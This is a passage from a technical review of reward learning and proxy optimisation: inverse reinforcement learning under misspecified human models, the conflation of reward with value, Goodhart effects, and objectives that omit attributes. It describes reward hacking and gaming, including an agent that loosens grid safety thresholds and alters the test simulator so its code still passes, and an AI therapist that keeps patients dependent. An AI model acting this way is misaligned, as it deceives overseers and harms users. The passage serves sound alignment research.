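To get further, the learner needs assumptions that it cannot get from observation alone, for example that people who regret a choice usually made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann formula already includes a strong one, that people are more likely to choose what they prefer, which rules out the traveller who hates trains. Their theorem therefore counts against the hope that a learner could work out people's biases and values together from one stream of behaviour, but not against a learner with a fixed and accurate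 observation model. Skalse and Abate (2024) mention in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases and values in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of values

Even a correct observation model leaves some features of the reward function open. Suppose one reward function gives a walker five extra points for entering a park and takes five points away when she leaves. If she does not discount later rewards, every route through the park has the same total as before, so her choice of route cannot reveal whether the bonus exists. This kind of change is called potential shaping. For a discount γ and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, it has the form

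$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action and *s'* the next state. Behaviour also fails to reveal how the reward for an action divides among its possible results. Someone who buys a lottery ticket shows what the ticket is worth to her on average, but not what each prize is worth. And multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are better than others. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these three ways.

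Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors with a distance called STARC, which ignores these differences. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ by potential shaping or by moving reward between the results of an action, it takes the smallest one and rescales it to length one. If *s(R)* is the result, the distance is

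$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert_2$$

This is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

For a single choice between a bus, a train and a flight, the calculation amounts to subtracting the average reward and rescaling. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the learner infers 0, 2 and 1, the distance is 0.5. The learner correctly ranks the bus last, but it books the train instead of the flight and so loses half of the difference in true reward between the best and worst options. The distance is also 0.5 between a reward function that values all the options equally and any that does not.

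The main argument for STARC is that its distance bounds regret, the true reward lost by relying on the learned reward function. A small distance guarantees that optimising the learned reward function leads to little regret, and a large distance means that some choice between policies would lead to a lot. Regret is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, so the distance does not distinguish a user with strong preferences from one who hardly cares.

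### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy exactly. The learner then looks for a reward function that would produce this policy under its observation model. Skalse and Abate ask how far this reward function can be from the true one if the person follows a different model.

The simplest observation model assumes that people always act optimally. Skalse and Abate show that it tolerates no errors. Even correct data can't fully determine a person's values under this model, because two people can agree on the best option and disagree about all the others.

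The Boltzmann model is more robust to such errors. For a sequence of decisions, the reward in its formula is the total a person would get by taking an action and then acting optimally. A learner that assumes this model will find a reward function with the right optimal policies even if the real person doesn't follow the formula, as long as they take every action occasionally and the best actions most often. For example, the person could be a traveller who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly late at night.

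The learner may also need to rank all policies correctly, for example because its user's favourite option is sold out. The only error that is sure to preserve this ranking is a wrong value for the rationality parameter β. If the learner assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, it infers rewards that are twice as large as they should be, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking can be wrong if β varies, for example between morning and night, and the learner assumes it is constant.

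A third common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for behaving randomly. The bonus gives people a reason to avoid plans that depend on getting every step right. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a traveller takes a direct train even though a route with several changes would be slightly faster if she caught every connection. Here, too, the inferred ranking of policies stays correct if α is wrong, but not if any other part of the model is wrong. For finding the optimal policies, this model's tolerance for error is between those of the other two.

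The Boltzmann model can therefore handle a good deal of random error, but not systematic error. In some situations, the person who keeps walking to a closed café and the student who puts off her paper both do the wrong thing more often than the right one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality takes their most frequent action to be the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that the model tolerates a deviation only when the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with nearly the same reward function would.

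Skalse and Abate prove that a learner can badly misjudge people's values even when their behaviour is close to what its model predicts. For any observation model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, and for any limit on how far behaviour may deviate from the model, some people within that limit will lead the learner to infer a reward function at nearly the maximum distance from the true one.

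Suppose a traveller values the flight 0.02 more than the train. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will fly 50.5 per cent of the time. If a slight habit lowers her actual rate to 49.5 per cent, the learner infers that she values the train 0.02 more than the flight. The inferred preferences are exactly the reverse of her true ones, at a distance of 1 from them.

The reversal lowers her reward by only 0.02 per trip, however. The people in this theorem have preferences that are weak compared with the noise in their choices, and STARC treats the loss as total because it measures the loss relative to the little that was at stake. The paper concedes that examples with rewards close to zero are not very worrying, but points out that requiring all reward functions to have a certain size would not exclude such cases. A traveller might give the flight 100 and the train 99.98, which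 are large rewards that still differ by only 0.02. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that small deviations in behaviour cause large absolute losses.

### A wrong discount or a wrong picture of the world

Observation models also contain assumptions about how much people discount the future and how they expect their actions to turn out. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate proved that if either assumption is wrong, the learner is not guaranteed to find the right optimal policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct results. Their later theorems show that this is not guaranteed, because however small the error, the learned reward function can be at least 0.5 from the true one.

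Suppose a traveller can go directly to a city, which is worth 0, or make a stopover that gives her a reward *a* now and a reward *b* one step later. She discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, and her choices show that the stopover is worth −1 to her. Many combinations of *a* and *b* would explain this:

| Reward now (*a*) | Reward later (*b*) | Value at a discount of 0.9 | Value at a discount of 0.95 |
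|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −91 | 100 | −1 | +4 |
| 89 | −100 | −1 | −6 |

All three travellers behave the same way, so an assistant that assumes a discount of 0.95 concludes for each that the stopover is worth −1 at that discount. For the second traveller, this value has the wrong sign. A better estimate of the discount would not rule out such errors. If the assistant assumed 0.901, it would make the same error about a traveller with *a* at −4,501 and *b* at 5,000.

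The example also shows why the theorem may be too pessimistic, since few people have feelings worth thousands of points that almost exactly cancel out. If the later reward can never exceed 10 points in either direction, a discount error of 0.001 changes the value of the stopover by at most 0.01 points. The error matters more over long periods, because one point per step forever is worth 100 points at a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 points at 0.999. Discounts are also hard to estimate, and Skalse and Abate note that published figures for people cover a fairly wide range.

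A wrong belief about the environment can cause a similar reversal. In an example from the same paper, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives a point for every move to the right, straight or diagonal. Another takes away a point for a move straight to the right and gives two points for a diagonal one. Under both, moves to the left have the opposite rewards. On the slippery floor, both give an average of one point for trying to go right, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 is 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor the agent never moves diagonally, so the second reward function makes it go left. A learner that wrongly believes the floor was dry while it watched can't tell which of the two reward functions the agent has.

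The two pictures can differ because the person is mistaken about the world, like the walker who does not know the café is closed.

Errors of this kind can cancel out, however, as long as the learner uses its inferred values only in the setting where it learned them. A Boltzmann learner with a wrong discount still finds a reward function that reproduces the person's policy exactly under that discount. If it then plans with the same wrong discount, its best action in every situation is the one the person takes most often. The assistant that assumes 0.95 avoids the stopover, just as the traveller does. The assistant goes wrong if someone corrects its discount without repeating the inference, or if it applies the same values to options the traveller never had. Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that, even when the observation model is correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the original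 environment but makes it impossible to guarantee good results in a new one. The cancellation is therefore only limited reassurance, because people want capable assistants for things they cannot do themselves.

All these theorems use a worst-case definition, under which a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model count as not robust. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the analysis to reward functions that are likely to occur. If a model is robust within a set that contains the true reward function 99 per cent of the time, and the learner looks only within that set, the inferred reward function is close to the true one at least 99 per cent of the time. A Bayesian prior could serve the same purpose by giving little weight to travellers with huge feelings that cancel. But a narrower set is more likely to leave out the true reward function, so restricting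 the set may protect the learner against one kind of misspecification while exposing it to another.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful answer to the same question in *On the sensitivity of reward inference to misspecified human models*. They agree that the worst case is bad, since an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. They report that experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human data, support the theory.

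The most important assumption is strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires every change in the inferred reward to make a noticeable difference to how well it explains the data. A single choice between two flights shows why this helps. If a user values one flight θ more than the other and β is 1, she picks it with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

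The slope of *p* with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*), so the same small change in *p* shifts the learner's estimate of θ more when *p* is close to 0 or 1. If a small bias raises the rate at which she picks the better flight from 60 to 60.9 per cent, the estimate is off by about 0.04. If the bias instead raises the rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent, an equally large change in behaviour, the estimate is off by 2.3. If she never picks the worse flight, the estimate has no upper limit.

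If all choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the slope is never below 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in behaviour causes an error of at most about 0.11 in θ. In this range, the failure is graceful. The bound gets weaker for options that people choose less often, and people very rarely choose what they consider disastrous. A user who refuses a dangerous airline 99 per cent of the time and one who refuses it 99.9 per cent of the time look almost the same, though the second may consider it far worse. Confusing them matters little if the learner only imitates its user, but much more if it weighs a small risk of disaster against a discount on the fare.

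Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which they say is usually false, and that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan do not show whether strong log-concavity typically holds. They also object to measuring error by the straight-line distance between reward functions. That distance can be huge when two reward functions rank everything the same way, for example if one is a thousand times the other, and tiny when they rank everything in opposite orders.

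The first two objections are most serious when the learner considers every possible reward function. Potential shaping then changes the reward without changing the predicted behaviour, so strong log-concavity cannot hold. It is much more likely to hold if the learner estimates only a few weights, such as those on price and duration, from varied choices. The objection about distance depends partly on what counts as a small loss. If the straight-line distance between two reward functions is small, they can rank policies in opposite orders only when the policies are nearly equal in value, because small errors everywhere limit the total loss. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's measure therefore suits a designer who cares about absolute losses, while STARC suits one who cares about what share of the possible benefit the user loses.

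Some evidence suggests that the favourable case is common. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues with many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. But Skalse and Abate also cite a study in which misjudging the options a person had was catastrophic in some cases.

### Means mistaken for ends

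*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an error that doesn't require carefully arranged reward functions, unlike the reversals caused by a wrong discount or a slippery floor. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may much prefer ice cream but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

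In formal terms, the assistant confuses reward with value. The reward *r(s)* is how good it is to be in state *s* for its own sake. The value *V\*(s)* is the total reward to expect from then on if everything goes as well as possible, compared with the best long-run average. Marklund and colleagues define a proxy that conflates the two to a degree κ, between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = (1 - \kappa)\, r + \kappa V^*$$

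Shifting the proxy or rescaling it makes no difference.

The main example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives nothing. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses one point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M*. After that it always returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

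With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on takes an average of 102 steps per round, 100 in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 99 points per round, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97.1 and the terminal goal about 99.0. The instrumental goal is worth so much because it is one step away from 100 points. An agent that treats these values as rewards stays at the instrumental goal forever, because it collects 97.1 per step there. If it continued to the terminal goal, it would collect both amounts only once per round, an average of about 1.9 per step.

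Far less conflation is enough to cause this. With κ at 2 per cent, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is about 0.96, slightly less than the 0.99 per step the agent can get by moving on, so it behaves perfectly. At 2.1 per cent the reward rises to about 1.06, and the agent stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible behaviour. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/*M*, so it approaches zero as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, the agent gets stuck if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

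An error of 2 per cent raises the reward at the instrumental goal by about two points, which is small compared with the 100 points at the terminal goal but twice the best average reward the agent could achieve. If the world would stay in the common state without an agent, the baseline is 0, and each step the agent makes the person worse off by about as much as a perfect agent would have made her better off.

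Standard preference learning can produce this error by itself. In a common method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The learner assumes that they choose according to the rewards within each clip:

$$P(\text{first clip chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{first}} \hat r(s_t) - \sum_{\text{second}} \hat r(s_t)\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. But people also consider the state the agent is in when a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that a person scores a clip by adding the value of its final state, *V\**, to the rewards collected during the clip.

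Suppose both clips show a single step from the same starting point. Then the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states where they end. The learner attributes this whole difference to reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states, the reward function it learns equals *V\** plus a constant. In the three-state world this leads to the worst possible behaviour whenever

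$$M > \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = 0.01, that means any *M* above about 1.01. When the learner confuses reward and value completely, the terminal goal does not have to be especially valuable.

The result requires some states that offer high reward but cannot be visited often, and others that have high value and are easy to visit often but give a reward well below average. If the high-reward states could be visited often, the agent could keep returning to the real goal. Without the other states, it would have no easily revisited state to get stuck in. The authors prove the result only for the three-state world, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

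Both properties are present in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb over a ladder to get a key. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent with a reward function learned from human feedback stayed at the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A system that learned to value these short successes could keep a patient repeating them for years, because a cured patient no longer needs therapy. Its provider would presumably notice and fix this fault, but the next version might get stuck at another intermediate step.

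A reward function can give credit for progress without changing the best policy. Potential shaping does this by rewarding the agent for climbing the ladder and subtracting the same amount when it climbs down. Rewarding the agent for being on the ladder causes the problem. Knox and colleagues, whose research Marklund and colleagues discuss, studied rewards that measure how much worse an action is than the best available one. An agent that optimises this measure exactly still behaves optimally, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly.

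A better observation model would remove the source of the error. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes a version of preference learning that includes the value of the final state in its model of human choice and estimates reward and value separately. He also suggests that a learner should keep asking about rewards while it acts. In his version of the King Midas story, the genie could have asked "are you really sure? even food?" before granting the wish.

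In the three-state world, the type of question matters. Asking for more comparisons between single steps would only make the learner more certain that the instrumental goal is worth 97 points. Marklund and colleagues expect somewhat longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, and here a mixture with slightly more than 2 per cent of value is enough to mislead the learner. But suppose the person compares a clip in which the agent spends 1,000 steps at the instrumental goal with one in which it keeps moving on. Including the value of the final state, she would score the first at about −900 and the second at roughly +970, whereas the learner would have predicted about 97,000 and 1,900. One such comparison would strongly contradict the learner's reward function, but a learner that is already sure of that function has no reason to ask for the comparison.

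## Theory of optimisation: what it costs to pursue a slightly wrong objective

If a value learner settles on a slightly wrong reward function, how much its user loses also depends on how hard the learner optimises. An assistant that chooses between two trains has few chances to run into an error in the function. One that searches millions of travel plans will probably come across the largest errors and may act on them.

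### When small errors cost little

The simplest result supports the graceful view. Let *R* be the true reward and *R̂* the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than *d* in any situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) writes the reward that a policy π earns as an average over the situations it leads to:

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mu_\pi}[R(s,a)]$$

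Here μ_π is the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Replacing the true reward with the proxy changes this average by at most *d*, whatever the policy. If π\* is the best policy under the true reward and π̂ is the best under the proxy, then

$$J(\pi^*, R) \le J(\pi^*, \hat R) + d \le J(\hat\pi, \hat R) + d \le J(\hat\pi, R) + 2d$$

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy reward than π̂. Following the proxy therefore loses at most 2*d* in average reward. Suppose an assistant predicts a traveller's ratings to within half a point. She would rate the train 8 and the bus 7.1, but the assistant predicts 7.5 and 7.6. It books the bus, so she loses 0.9 points, just under the limit of 1.

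This guarantee holds however many options the assistant has and however well it searches through them. It is useful only if *d* is small compared with the difference in value between the best and worst policies. In the three-state example, where means were mistaken for ends, the error was about as large as that difference.

The STARC distance gives a more general guarantee of this kind, bounding worst-case regret from both above and below. *STARC* (2023) proves that any other distance with both bounds agrees with it up to constant factors.

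Overestimates and underestimates do not do equal damage, though. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) separates them. If *f* is the true value of an option, *f̂* the proxy, *x\** the best option and *x̂* the one that the proxy ranks first, then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \inf_x \big\{ [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big\} + \sup_x \big\{ \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\}$$

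The infimum term is small if the proxy fairly scores at least one good option. The supremum term is the proxy's largest overestimate. If no error exceeds *d*, each term is at most *d*, which gives the same bound of 2*d*.

Suppose an assistant books the hotel it rates highest out of 1,000. If it badly underrates 999 of them but is right about one excellent hotel, its user loses almost nothing. Now suppose it is right about 999 hotels, the best of which deserves a 9, but gives a 9.5 to one that deserves a 1. It books that one and the user loses 8 points, even though the assistant's average error over all the hotels is less than 0.01.

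### Why learned rewards rarely qualify

Designers can usually check only the average error of a learned reward function on data like its training data. Suppose this average is 0.01 points, and one airline accounts for one booking in a thousand. The predicted rating for that airline could be wrong by 10 points without raising the average above 0.01. If the assistant then books only this airline, the error is 10 points on every trip. In general, a policy that reaches some situations *k* times as often as they appear in the data can have an average error *k* times as large.

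Optimisation tends to produce this kind of shift. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which an optimised policy makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between proxy and true reward in ordinary traffic doesn't show how the two relate under the optimised policy. The policy mostly reaches situations with high proxy reward and low true reward that ordinary driving almost never reaches.

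The paper also proves how much true reward must improve if the policy stays close to a base policy, such as the way people already drive. Let *r* be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let Δ stand for the improvement over that policy. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations σ, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \hat R}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

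The χ² term measures how far the situations the new policy encounters differ from those the base policy encounters. If the new policy stays entirely within situations that make up 10 per cent of the base policy's time, χ² is at least 9. With a correlation of 0.9, proxy reward must then rise by 1.3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. The required rise is 4.3 standard deviations for situations that make up 1 per cent of the base policy's time, and over 400 for those that make up one millionth.

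A designer can use the bound by subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward for departing from the base policy. This protects against what *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls reward hacking, where optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than under the base policy. The drawback is that the system can't pursue a much better plan if nobody has tried anything like it.

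Another remedy is for the learner to give low scores to options on which it has little data. This removes most of the overestimates, so the learner needs good data about some good option but not about every bad one. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a guarantee of this kind for language models that learn from human preferences. As the number of comparisons grows, its algorithm approaches the performance of a good policy, provided the comparisons cover that policy well enough, even if they include little data on many other responses.

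This kind of pessimism depends on the learner's uncertainty covering what its objective leaves out. The travel assistant that ignores safety would not lower an airline's score for being dangerous.

### What happens at the extremes

In practice, an error may have no upper limit. The simplest model of this case is

$$U = V + X$$

where *U* is an option's proxy score, *V* its true value and *X* an error that is independent of *V*. Suppose both *V* and *X* follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores 10, its expected true value is 5, because the true value and the error are equally likely sources of the high score. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but a higher score still means a better option on average.

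The result changes completely if the error has a heavy tail. The last column of this table uses an error with the same standard deviation that follows a rescaled *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom:

| Proxy score | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If true value and error follow the same bell curve, a score of 10 most likely comes from about 5 of each, because a 10 in either one alone is so rare. If the error has a heavy tail instead, one huge error is much more likely than two fairly large contributions, so an option with an extreme score probably has an ordinary true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value falls back to its ordinary average as the score increases.

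This loses the gain that optimisation was supposed to bring, but it need not leave anyone below baseline. An option picked at random would also give the user an expected value of 0.

Developers of language models often try to limit such problems by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its base model. Kwa and colleagues show why this fails when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the base model produces a response with a proxy reward above one million once in a trillion attempts, and training raises this to once in 100,000. Average proxy reward rises by about 10, but the divergence is less than 0.0002 nats, so the penalty is negligible. The trained model behaves almost exactly like the base model, so its true utility is almost the same. If the probability of a reward above *t* instead fell exponentially, as *e*^(−*t*), the same increase in average reward would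 require a divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open-source reward models for heavy tails, using 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. But the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true utility, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

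El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how selective a decision-maker can be before the proxy stops helping. If true value and error both follow bell curves, and the error is one tenth as large as the variation in true value, the proxy remains useful until the decision-maker is selecting roughly the best of 5 × 10²¹ options. But if true value lies between fixed limits and the error follows a power law, a common type of heavy tail, the expected true value first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to where it started.

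A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Suppose an option needs a score of at least 10 to be selected. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, selected options with a true value of 0 have an average score of 16.7, while those with a true value of 1 average 16. Among selected options, a higher score therefore suggests a lower true value.

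For errors of this type, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing only from the top half may be too selective. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing safely from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The limit is much less strict if true values vary widely too. In one of their examples, true value and error both followed power laws, and the proxy became harmful only when selection was stricter than about one option in four million, even though the error had the heavier tail. If true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top options approaches 1, and stronger selection makes the proxy more reliable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises these results as a gradual deterioration, in which optimisation goes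 from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the true value's. "Harmful" here means that the result is worse than if optimisation had stopped earlier, though it can still be better than if optimisation had never started.

### When the worst options have the largest errors

If the error depends on the true value, optimising the proxy can greatly reduce true value instead of just failing to increase it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of true value. But its tail is slightly heavier for worse options, with a power-law exponent that drops from 5 for the best towards 4 for the worst. Strong enough selection on the proxy therefore favours the worst options, and the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit.

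A value learner could plausibly have errors of this type. It usually learns from ordinary choices, so it may have the least evidence about plans so bad that nobody would consider them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence is much less of a problem for bell curves. If the goal has variance *a*, the error variance *b* and the two have covariance *c*, the expected true value of options that score above a high threshold *m* is approximately

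$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

The assumption that the goal varies more than the error guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive, so the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold. More generally, *a* + *c* is the covariance between the proxy and the goal, so under bell curves a proxy that helps at low thresholds never becomes harmful at higher ones.

They also give a heavy-tailed example in which true value is never below zero and averages 1, and large errors are most common when true value is close to zero. With a suitable choice of constants, options that score above 10 have an expected true value of only about 0.01. As the threshold rises, this approaches zero, the worst value possible. A lighter tail makes the result worse in this example, since increasing the power-law exponent from 3 to 5 lowers the expected true value of options scoring above 10 to 0.0001. So the weight of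 the tail alone doesn't determine how dangerous a proxy is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a mistake closer to value learning. A recommendation system shows a user content, represented by a number, and she says whether she would have preferred a higher or lower number. Her answers depend partly on her lasting taste and partly on what the system has already shown her. The designers know her lasting taste exactly but give it ten times too much weight, so they underestimate how easily she becomes addicted. They try 100,000 versions of the algorithm and pick the one they predict will satisfy her most over 100 rounds. Predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across the versions. The best version would have given her a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the one the designers choose gives her 986.

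The simulation uses a measure of satisfaction that makes large errors likely, because one near-perfect match can add as many as 100,000 points while a moderately good one adds very little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that an error in one number in an observation model can ruin the selected policy even when the proxy has a fairly high correlation with the goal.

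### Goals that leave something out

The travel assistant's error is that it ignores safety, and safety costs money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this type of error in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only *J* of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources.

One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality because these are easier to measure.

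Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16, and that none of the four can fall below zero. At first the system raises utility, because it gains much more revenue and engagement than it gives up in diversity and well-being. Utility peaks at 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy is then only 10, so the system keeps raising it until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The proxy and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than it was at the start.

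Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to do better on its objective. But a minimum need not be terrible. For example, if strict regulation keeps even the cheapest airline fairly safe, an assistant that ignores safety when booking flights can do only limited harm.

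To prove that utility eventually falls below any given level, they need stronger conditions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, including the omitted ones.
- More of any attribute uses up some of the shared resources.
- A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less relative to its cost as people get more of it.
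- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh everything the robot gains.
- The objective never changes, and the robot pushes it as far as it will go.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every starting point, every choice of *J* attributes and every method of optimisation. The third condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete objective would let the robot raise its proxy's value as far as possible while repeatedly returning to states that people find acceptable.

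Uncertainty about how to weigh the included attributes does not protect people here, because an average of reward functions that all omit safety also omits safety. But if any hypothesis with positive probability includes safety, the averaged objective depends on safety and the theorem no longer applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot hold constant every attribute that its objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a true gain, provided the objective values the included attributes correctly. This is difficult because the robot has to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

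The other remedy is to let people replace the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacted, so the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute omitted from its objective only when it uses the resources this frees.

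They then rank the attributes by sensitivity, the utility a person gains from an attribute per unit of resources. If the objective includes the *J* most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot will certainly improve utility as long as it stays close to the current state. The person updates the objective before the robot moves too far, and can repeat this until the top *J* + 1 attributes are equally sensitive. In the recommendation example, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 at the start and diversity only 0.07, so revenue and engagement are the ones to include. All four attributes are equally sensitive when each has a value of 5, and the designers should stop there. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant, and the designers always include the most and least sensitive attributes in its objective, the process converges to the best possible state.

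This supports the graceful view, but it assumes a lot. People have to see how the world is changing, know which attributes matter most to them at the moment, and react before the robot has changed the world too much. The robot must not interfere when they try to correct it.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed consequentialist proxy reward, which scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's true preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe.

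In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to reduce the number of outages and keep the code passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. There are then fewer outages but a greater risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

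The theorem compares the agent's performance with a safety threshold *V*^†. This threshold is no higher than the value people could expect from a policy chosen without any information, which they describe as useless but harmless. A random robot, for instance, would probably just fall over. The other reference point is what happens when a very capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to anyone's wishes. If the true value of this has mean *V̄* and standard deviation *σ̄*, then staying at or above the threshold requires

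$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; D\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true and proxy rewards, which is a lower limit on the number of bits the designer must supply. On the right, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *V*^† and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2. It is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The attainability *p*_att(*o*) is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring about outcome *o* would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

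A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose all possible outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which. The agent will then bring about the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. The designer therefore has to make a safe outcome likely to rank first in every group, which takes a million times as much information as doing so for one group.

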